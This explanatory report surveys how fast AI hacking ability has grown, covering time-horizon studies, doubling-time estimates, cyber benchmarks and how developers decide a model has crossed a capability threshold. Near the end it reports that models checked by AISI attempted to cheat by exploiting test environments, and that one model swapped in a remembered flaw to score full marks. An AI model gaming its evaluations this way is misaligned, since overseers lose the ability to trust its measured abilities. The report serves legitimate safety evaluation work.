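# How fast AI hacking ability has grown, and how AI developers have judged when it becomes dangerous

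## What is measured and what a capability threshold is

Offensive cyber capability is the ability of an AI model to find security flaws in computer systems, exploit them and carry out intrusions. Defenders want much the same ability, because someone who finds a flaw can repair it instead of exploiting it. The ability has grown quickly in frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. The companies that build these models have promised, in published policies, to strengthen protections once a model passes a stated level of danger, and they judge where each of their own models stands.

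### Flaws, exploits and practice grounds

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, like a hotel side door that fails to latch in cold weather. In computing, the flaw is usually in software or its settings, but the glossary published by NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weak procedures and internal controls, such as leaving the hotel's master key on the desk. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that uses a software flaw to get in, the equivalent of pushing the hotel door open on a cold night. Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate tasks, and some tests score only one of them.

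A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre listed 15 vulnerabilities that were routinely exploited in 2023. Attackers had first used most of them as zero-days, compared with fewer than half the year before, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC cyber warning over zero-day vulnerabilities*.

A hardened target is a system with up-to-date software and current protections. There is no settled standard for how much protection a system needs to count as hardened. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes little consensus on what "best practice" security means, although several of these companies rely on such terms in their policies.

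Testers measure hacking ability with practice tasks. A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to get from an entry point to a target deeper inside. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, runs a range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the networks in these ranges are small and undefended, and that the model starts with some access already.

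### A model as an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and lets it work over many steps. The scaffold gives the model a description of the task, runs the command the model writes in response, and adds the output to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, and the cycle repeats until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for instance, describes connecting the model to a Linux machine with common security tools installed, through a "harness" (another word for a scaffold) that lets it run commands much as a person would. The model and scaffold together make an agent. A score on an agent test depends on the whole setup, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes the score as the product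 of model, scaffold and token budget.

Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. The token budget is the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt at a task. AISI tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a given success rate, here 80%. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the time horizon at the frontier was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Long tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts them off first, and the tester records a failure when the model may only have run out of tokens.

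In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is a little over four doublings. An average attempt under the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, which would not deter many attackers.

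Safeguards also lower scores. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can look like a failed task even though it isn't evidence of what the model can do. OpenAI reports that on one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately cautious answer 30% of the time, and its score dipped only because of those answers. OpenAI counts such answers as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it also tests versions that hardly ever refuse, with the best scaffolds it can get. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result of any one round as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better scaffold.

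Conversely, a score measured without safeguards does not show what an ordinary customer can get from a model. The results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about a model the company was then preparing to release, came from a special access programme for security work, not the default version.

### The parts of a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance by a developer, that triggers stronger safeguards. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, and that nine of those policies contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls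 on its signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

A company could base its threshold on the computing power used in training, or on an estimate of risk, instead of on capability. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk would be the most relevant measure, but nobody can estimate it reliably. The Frontier Model Forum presents capability as a workable compromise because it is a better proxy for risk than computing power and easier to measure than risk itself. Some companies, including Meta, start instead from a harmful outcome and ask how much a model would contribute to it.

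OpenAI's framework is the clearest example of how a capability threshold is defined. It starts with a written description of an ability that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. For hacking, most companies describe versions of two abilities: helping people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack with no human involved.

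Nobody can safely test either ability in full, because that would mean letting a model attack real targets. OpenAI instead runs automated tests as a substitute. For these it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores at which a model may have reached the capability threshold. It can also add slower work, such as probing by human experts. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders then weighs the results with other available evidence. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. Company leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A model at the level OpenAI calls High needs safeguards before release, and a model at the level it calls Critical needs them during development as well.

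The link between a threshold's description and the tests for it is weak. Descriptions use words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which leave each company to judge how much help is too much. The people who make that judgment work for the company that wants to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the field does not yet know which combination of evidence is enough to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

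### Three verdicts

Developers reach one of three judgements about a model: they have shown that it is past the capability threshold, they have shown that it is short of the threshold, or they cannot rule out that it is past. The third is often the strongest conclusion the tests can support.

When OpenAI assessed GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, it looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It matched one test to each skill. Passing all three, OpenAI wrote, is "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. If that is right, failing any one test shows that a model is below High, but even top scores on all three can't show that it has reached High.

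OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model in the series, as very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold, and later explained that it lacked operational consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed every evaluation, and OpenAI treated it as High while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

This is a precautionary designation, in which the developer treats a model as past a threshold because it cannot show that the model is below it. The practice is older than the cyber cases. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections to keep it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the company had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required those protections for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

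Showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold takes evidence much closer to the ability the threshold describes. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It then ran more evaluations, and in expert-led assessments Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical level. These exploits are much better evidence than a puzzle score, but the conclusion still requires some judgement because the threshold's description refers to many hardened systems and the published account of the expert assessments covers two.

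Every score is a lower bound on what a model can do, so a finding that a model is below a threshold is less secure than it sounds. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A gain of that size could put the model over a threshold without any change to the model itself.

### Two base rates

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases, and it gives a starting point for judging the next one. Two base rates are relevant here.

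Growth in measured ability is usually reported as a doubling time, the number of months in which the time horizon doubles. With a doubling time of *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they marked a new trend or an isolated jump.

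The verdict rate is how quickly a developer moves from one verdict to a more serious one. In November 2025 OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High. By February 5, 2026 it could not rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex. Six months later it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and 25 days after that it firmly concluded that Astra was Critical.

A doubling time measures how fast AI hacking ability is growing, but it does not specify the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. AISI states that its evidence does not show when AI will reach a particular threshold.

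Both rates also rest on few cases. The longest horizons in AISI's data depend on six tasks of eight hours or more, for which it has only a few human timings, and the trend is based on a small number of models. But the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The token budget matters more. For models released over the year to mid-2026, AISI found the trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which makes the doubling time more than a third shorter.

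The verdict rate is based on even less data. OpenAI's sequence gives three intervals, which are not independent because the company applied its own framework each time and kept revising its tests. Companies also tend to issue verdicts when they have a model to release, so the intervals partly reflect release schedules. Other developers add cases, but their thresholds are worded differently, and one company's "cannot rule out" is not equivalent to another's "past the line".

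### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence measure different aspects of AI hacking ability. Time-horizon studies measure how long a task a model can finish alone, which allows comparison across years. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, measure the share a model solves. They stop being useful at saturation, when models score so high that the tasks no longer separate them. Cyber ranges test whether a model can string many steps together. Comparisons with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, indicate how long an ability stays available only behind a company's safeguards. Counts of flaws found in real software measure discovery outside the laboratory, and incident records show use by actual attackers, to the extent that it is reported. Controlled trials compare people working with and without AI help to measure how much a model adds to human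 skill. Forecasts record what informed people expected, which can then be compared with what happened. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) ranked evidence on a scale from no demonstrated effect, through research papers and early real attacks, to large-scale use. It placed most AI-driven attacks on software at the research stage but found that AI-driven deception of people, such as phishing, had already reached large scale.

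## Studies of how long a hacking task AI can complete

METR introduced the time horizon, which measures AI ability by the length of task an AI can complete, in March 2025 to track progress in software engineering. Within a few months, researchers were also using it for hacking. Most people have some feel for the difference between a six-minute job and one that takes a working day, whereas a score of 60% on a benchmark means little to an outsider and can't be compared with 60% on a different benchmark. Published estimates of the hacking horizon's doubling time range from 4.7 to 9.8 months. Much of the spread comes from how the researchers timed their tasks and which year they started counting from.

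### How the method works

The method starts with a set of tasks of very different lengths. In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks and gave them to people and AI agents. They recorded how long people took when they succeeded and how often each agent succeeded. Timing experts is slow and expensive, so most later studies estimate at least some of the human times.

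The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results. A model nearly always succeeds at very short tasks and nearly always fails at very long ones, and a logistic curve describes the slide from one to the other:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $\beta$ is the difficulty of the task, and $a$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. The formula comes from exam statistics, where examiners use it to compare students who took different tests. According to Peters (2025), a software engineer who was among the first to apply the method to hacking, METR's key idea was to measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. In practice, $\beta$ is the logarithm of the time an expert needs.

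The 50% horizon is the task length at which $\beta$ equals $\theta$, because the exponent is then zero and the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which $e^{-a(\theta-\beta)}$ equals one quarter, which is $4^{-1/a}$ times the 50% horizon. If $a$ is 1, a model that completes four-hour tasks half the time completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time. The two horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter, so a 50% figure from one study and an 80% figure from another can differ severalfold even for the same model.

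Finally, the researchers plot the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. A straight line on that scale represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

With 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI would expect it to complete 80% of hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in AISI's own collection. The model itself may take much less or much more time than the expert.

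The weakest assumption in these studies is that the time a task takes a human measures its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 software tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve in place of METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Their curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. While the leading models pass through a flat stretch, a modest gain in ability looks like rapid growth. The study covered software tasks, and hacking tasks could have flat stretches elsewhere or none at all.

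### Who timed the tasks

Peters published the first of the hacking estimates in July 2025, as a self-funded hobby project. He combined five benchmarks containing 552 tasks. About two thirds were short exercises in writing terminal commands, most of which an expert would finish in seconds. The rest were capture-the-flag puzzles from school, university and international competitions, the longest of which had taken the winning team 25 hours. He fitted the trend to seven models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every five months. The best models at the time had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

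Peters acknowledged that each model tried each task only once and that few tasks were longer than ten minutes. This is probably why the small o4-mini came out slightly ahead of o3, OpenAI's larger model. He also noted that many of the puzzles and their solutions were already public, so models had probably seen some in training. He found models searching the web for published solutions several times before he restricted their network access.

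The human times were even less reliable. Only the 40 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of puzzles from international competitions, came with real timings. Those timings recorded the first of many strong teams to solve each puzzle, often with several people working at once. Peters estimated the other times himself, mostly with help from an AI model, and used Cybench as his reference for the other puzzles. If the reference times are too short, they make the horizons too short as well. His six-minute horizon was about a tenth of what METR had found for software, and in reply to a reader Peters agreed that the fast reference times could explain a significant part of the gap.

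Peters and a collaborator, Jack Payne, then set out to repeat the work more rigorously. In November 2025, Peters published their plan to pay a security professional for time estimates and run each model three to five times per task. They would also add benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities, because every long task in the first study had come from a competition. The project grew into a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation. In a recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus offered security professionals paid work on tasks matched to their skills.

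Clark (2026) quotes the study's main results in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. The study drew on seven benchmarks and 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months across all frontier models since 2019, and every 5.7 months across models released since 2024. The two newest frontier models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours and were above both trend lines.

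Peters's estimate of 5 months covers the whole period since 2019. The comparable figure is 9.8 months, which is a large disagreement, so the 5.7-month figure does not confirm his estimate.

Much of it probably comes from the timings. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an undated third-party summary of the Lyptus study, lists the range of human times for each benchmark. The Cybench tasks run from 2 minutes to 25 hours in Peters's version and from 37 minutes to a little over 6 hours in the Lyptus version, though the two studies may not have used exactly the same puzzles. Across all benchmarks, Peters's times run from half a second to 25 hours and the Lyptus times from 5 seconds to just under 7 hours.

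The professionals' times made the short tasks longer and the longest tasks shorter. This narrowed the range of task times, so the same improvement in the models now covers fewer doublings, and each doubling takes longer. Multiplying every task time by ten would have made every horizon ten times longer but left the doubling time unchanged.

The effect is clearest for the earliest models. If the horizon had doubled every five months to reach six minutes in mid-2025, GPT-2's horizon would have been a few hundredths of a second, far shorter than any task Peters used. In the Lyptus data, GPT-2's horizon is about 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The 9.8-month doubling time is the better estimate of the long-run rate because professionals checked the scale it is based on.

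### Why the curves do not join

One study gives a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, and the other gives 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Together, these figures would imply that the horizon doubled five times in eight to ten months, or at least once every two months. Lyptus found much slower growth when it tested models from both dates on a single set of tasks, so most of the apparent increase comes from differences in how the two studies measured the horizon.

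AISI's figures use a third scale, because AISI wrote or chose its own tasks and reports the 80% horizon. Even under identical conditions, horizons vary greatly with the kind of task. METR (2026) notes that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter.

Changing how task length is measured affects doubling times less than horizons, because multiplying every task length by the same factor changes the horizon but not the doubling time. However, the Cybench timings show that two ways of measuring task length do not always differ by a constant factor.

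### What a larger token budget adds

Lyptus gave each model two million tokens per task. When it raised the limit to ten million for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. If horizons double every 5.7 months, an increase that large would otherwise take about ten months of new models.

There are two reasons to discount the 10.5-hour figure somewhat. According to the third-party summary, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed. The model would have passed some of those on a second try even with the old limit, and its earlier successes had no chance to become failures. The longest task in the study was also shorter than seven hours, so the figure is an extrapolation from the fitted curve.

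The size of the effect is still believable, because AISI found a similar one. AISI's estimate of the frontier horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget therefore multiplied the horizon by about 1.6, compared with 1.7 in the Lyptus test. The models and success rates were different, so the close match may be partly luck.

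AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens, though an attacker has no particular reason to stop there. Without a cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. The cap also lets AISI compare models from different years on equal terms. But recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so the cap probably makes growth look slower than it is and AISI's doubling times too long. AISI also uses a simple scaffold, which lowers scores further.

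### AISI's revisions

AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as breaking into web applications and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

AISI first estimated the doubling time at eight months for both the 50% and the 80% success rates. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of two years of testing, gives the same figure for progress "in some areas".

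The revised estimate of 4.7 months counts only from late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in text before they answer, appeared. A later starting date has also shortened the doubling time in other data, from 9.8 months to 5.7 in the Lyptus study, and from 196 days to 89 in METR's software data when the count starts in 2024 rather than 2019. This pattern could reflect real acceleration, or an uneven trend where the researcher picked the starting date after seeing where the line bends. AISI had a technical reason for its starting date, which makes the second explanation less worrying, but the data since late 2024 cover little more than a year.

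When AISI left out one model at a time, it found doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months, which correspond to growth of between 5.3 and 7.6 times a year. This tests whether the estimate depends on any one model, but it can't detect an error that affects every model alike, such as experts judging that a long task needs ten hours when it needs four.

Such errors would matter most for the six longest tasks, for which AISI has few human timings. Even the longest takes an expert only 12 hours. Choosing six different long tasks could have produced noticeably longer or shorter horizons for the best models.

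AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Under the usual cap, Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Estimating a model's horizon reliably requires tasks long enough that the model often fails, and AISI no longer had any. The results are fairly good evidence that both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI couldn't put a reliable upper limit on their horizons.

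The version of Mythos Preview in these results was also newer than the one AISI first tested, and better at hacking. AISI points out that a later version of the same model can noticeably change its estimate of what the best models can do. A chart with one point per release doesn't show progress between versions of the same model.

*NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote of "a significant step up in cyber capability" in December 2026, after two models had solved AISI's hardest cyber range. A range result doesn't yield a doubling time, so it doesn't show which trend the newer models are following.

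### What the doubling times amount to

The estimates look closer together than they are, because the differences compound. Take a model with a horizon of one hour and let the horizon grow at each of the four rates:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |
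| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 hours | 18.5 hours |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 hours | 34 hours |

After two years, AI would be able to complete hacking tasks that take most of a working day at the slowest rate, and most of a working week at the fastest. Which rate is right hardly matters for planning a few months ahead, but it matters a great deal to a company deciding in 2026 what protections its models will need in 2028.

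The two slower rates look out of date. The Lyptus figure of 9.8 months includes 2019 to 2023, when progress was slower, and AISI has replaced its earlier estimate of 8 months. The newest models in both studies did better than even the faster trends predict, and the evidence on token budgets also suggests faster growth. A doubling time of 4.7 months is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the period since late 2024, though the true rate is more likely to be faster than slower.

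### The comparison with software

METR's software data are the best outside check on AISI's estimate, because METR uses different tasks and has tested more models. AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's results using the same method as for its own, with an 80% success rate and models from late 2024 onwards. The result was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it, close to the 4.7 months AISI found for hacking.

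The agreement makes it unlikely that the growth in hacking ability comes from a peculiarity of AISI's tasks. The evidence is not fully independent, because the two data sets include many of the same models and both rest on the assumption that the time a human needs for a task measures its difficulty. Peters suggested that the two trends are similar because the same things drive them, such as larger models and more computation when the models are used. If so, hacking ability will probably keep improving as long as general ability does, whether or not developers train for it.

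The match also depends on which METR estimate is used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has the 50% horizon doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. Doubling every 89 days implies growth of about 17 times a year, roughly three times the annual growth implied by AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

*Time Horizon 1.1* also shows how much revising the tests can change a trend. METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and removed or repaired some faulty ones. It also switched to different testing software and re-estimated fewer models. METR attributes the changes in individual horizons mainly to the new tasks and chance, and only a small share to the software. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because estimates for old models fell and those for new ones rose, the trend became steeper,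 and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the tasks were the same in both versions. A different handful of long tasks could noticeably shift AISI's hacking trend too.

METR has run into the same limit as AISI. It more than doubled the number of its tasks that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but has human timings for only five of them. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an error range of 170 to 729 minutes. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, follows METR's rule for fitting the trend and leaves out every model measured above 16 hours.

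A rule like that keeps bad measurements out of the trend, but it also removes the most capable models. Keeping them in would require many more tasks that take people several days, and timing one skilled professional on a 40-hour hacking task takes a week of their working time.

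## Scores on fixed sets of security tasks

Measuring the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves is simpler than measuring its time horizon, because it doesn't require timing humans. Testers have tried successive generations of models on several sets of hacking tasks. Scores on most sets rose from low levels to well over half within about two years, and one public set had a perfect score less than four months after its first published results. These scores are strong evidence that the models improved, but they don't reliably show how fast.

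### Private task sets

AISI sorts its hacking tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to solve them: technical non-expert, apprentice (less than a year), practitioner, and expert (typically more than ten years). In early 2024 the best models succeeded on apprentice-level tasks just over 10% of the time. AISI first saw models average above 20% in the last quarter of 2024, and by the third quarter of 2025 the top models averaged 50%. The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 85% in April 2026, in the same top group as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. The apprentice-level tasks were useful for comparing models for roughly two years, but by spring 2026 they did little to separate the best ones.

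Models started improving later on the expert-level tasks, but they improved faster. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Part of that 73% comes from a larger token budget. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the expert-level tasks and 2.5 million on the apprentice-level ones. Scores also depend on the scaffold. When AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model, the model's success rate on a separate set of development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. Gains of that size are small next to the rise since early 2024, but large enough to make it harder to compare two models released a few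 months apart.

Irregular also keeps its tasks private. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* covers 18 months of testing, up to late 2025, on its Atomic Tasks. Each is a self-contained test of a basic skill, such as analysing an unfamiliar network protocol. Models improved steadily on the easy and medium tiers. On the hard tier, which requires expert-level research skills, they scored near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 20 of the 22 tasks in Irregular's Atomic Challenges suite, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

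Irregular attributes the jump on the hard tier to better reasoning, better training data, and better scaffolds and tools. Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation, because Irregular designs its tasks to avoid overlap with public ones. Better models don't explain the whole jump, because each point on Irregular's chart averages several leading models of the time, and the scaffolds changed between rounds.

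### Why a percentage is not a growth rate

A jump from near zero to 60% in about half a year looks like a sudden acceleration, but steady progress can produce the same picture. The logistic curve behind the time-horizon studies shows why. Take a set of tasks that are all equally hard, and a series of models whose ability rises by one unit every six months. If the first model is four units below the difficulty of the tasks, and the steepness $a$ is 1, the scores over four years are:

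$$2\%,\ 5\%,\ 12\%,\ 27\%,\ 50\%,\ 73\%,\ 88\%,\ 95\%,\ 98\%$$

The score rises by 10 points in the first year, 38 in each of the next two and 10 in the fourth, although ability grows at the same rate throughout. Someone who looked only at the first two years would report that progress was accelerating, or that it was stalling if they looked only at the last two.

Real sets mix easy and hard tasks, which makes the curve rise more gradually, and its shape depends largely on the choice of tasks. A tier of tasks that are all about equally hard, such as Irregular's hard tier, will tend to show a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. The 60% figure is good evidence that models gained an ability they had lacked a few months earlier, but the scores can't show whether progress also sped up in those months.

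Scores also distinguish poorly between models at either end of the scale. A model that narrowly fails every task scores zero, the same as one that makes no progress, and a model that barely completes every task scores 100%, the same as one that could complete much harder tasks. Percentage scores also don't give a doubling time, because a percentage can't keep doubling. The time-horizon studies can report a doubling time because they convert scores into human working time.

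### GPT-5 against human teams

Competitions compare models with people instead of with earlier models. Organisers write new puzzles for each event, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, entered GPT-5 in three capture-the-flag competitions in 2025. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the model finished 25th of 368 active teams in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's eight highest-rated capture-the-flag events. The teams immediately above and below it ranked third and seventh in the world. In the other two events it came 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518, ahead of roughly nine teams in ten.

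The comparison is with teams rather than individual experts, and a team counted as active if it solved a single puzzle. Fields that large probably include many casual entrants, so beating 93% of the teams is less impressive than it sounds. Finishing between two of the world's best teams is more impressive, though even strong teams don't always try their hardest in a qualifying round.

GPT-5 was also fast. It took 35 minutes to solve one puzzle that only 32 of the 368 teams solved. Half of those 32 teams took almost six hours or longer after the puzzle appeared, though the fastest took 25 minutes. GPT-5 was in the top three for about a third of the ASIS event and then slipped back. This suggests that it quickly solved the puzzles it could and then got stuck, while the best human teams kept solving more. It also had some human help. The researchers pasted some puzzles into ChatGPT by hand and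 showed the model the error message when an answer was wrong.

A contest ranking is no better than a percentage score for tracking growth, because the puzzles and the opponents change every year. The opponents also have AI now. Reworr and colleagues estimate that at least a quarter of the participants in another event's capture-the-flag contest were using it.

### How long public benchmarks lasted

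Scores on Cybench, a set of 40 competition puzzles that both Peters and Lyptus used, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular. Most models scored below 25% in late 2024, and scores rose fastest in the second half of 2025. A model that scores 82% has only about seven puzzles left to solve, too few to learn much about how its successor compares.

The Cybench record has two weaknesses. Many of the scores come from developers' own reports, some of which covered only part of the set. The chart also shows reduced scores for some older models to correct for contamination, the presence of test material, or something close to it, in a model's training data. Correcting old scores but not new ones makes the rise look steeper than it was, unless the newer models gained nothing from contamination. That seems unlikely, since the puzzles had been public for longer when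 developers trained the newer models.

CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit published vulnerabilities in web applications. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) notes in its review of earlier tests that the best agents succeeded on up to 13% of CVE-Bench's tasks when it appeared in 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench as saturated, along with its internal set of capture-the-flag tasks. CVE-Bench was therefore useful for less than two years, and probably much less, because developers usually keep reporting a test for a while after it stops separating models.

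CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. It mainly measures whether a model can reproduce a known flaw by making the software crash, which is far short of a working exploit. Lee and Brumley tested both abilities on a different set of 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24, but neither model completed an exploit in the main version of the test. A high CyberGym score is therefore strong evidence that a model can reproduce known flaws, but much weaker evidence that it can exploit them.

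### ExploitBench, from first results to a perfect score

Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench on May 15, 2026, to measure how well AI models turn crashes into exploits. Its 41 vulnerabilities are all in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Edge and several other browsers. V8 is hardened against attack, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a complete working exploit for one of these flaws. The model receives a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, so the benchmark does not test whether it can find flaws.

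Automated checks award up to 16 marks per vulnerability. The first is for reaching the faulty code, and the last is for running code of the attacker's choice, which is a complete exploit. None of the eight publicly available models in the first round completed an exploit in the main version of the test, but the partial marks showed that some got much further than others, a difference that a pass-or-fail test would have hidden. GPT-5.5 completed one when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview, which was not public, completed 18 of the 41, at an average cost of about $204 per attempt.

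In July, the leading models still scored differently on ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK and US government testing institutes used it to compare the Chinese model Kimi K3 with others. On September 3, six weeks later and less than sixteen weeks after the benchmark's release, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested.

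Astra's 100% and Mythos Preview's 44% (18 out of 41) are not directly comparable because they use different scoring rules. Lee and Brumley counted complete exploits, with three attempts at each flaw. OpenAI counted every distinct mark earned in any of five attempts at a flaw, gave full marks if any attempt produced a complete exploit, and averaged the results across the 41 flaws. A model that earned half the marks on every flaw but completed no exploits would score 50% under OpenAI's rule and zero under Lee and Brumley's. Only a score of 100% means the same thing under both rules, which is that Astra completed an exploit in all 41 tasks. The 78.5% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, includes an unknown amount of partial credit.

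OpenAI also warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's score. In one task, Astra was given the details of a flaw from 2023 and failed to build an exploit for it. It then recalled a different published flaw, exploited that, and got full marks. A real attacker would not care which flaw worked, so the result is still some evidence of danger, but the task was meant to test whether Astra could exploit the flaw it was given.

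Cheating, like contamination, can let a model pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it, for instance by exploiting the test environment instead of doing the task.

### The version built from new vulnerabilities

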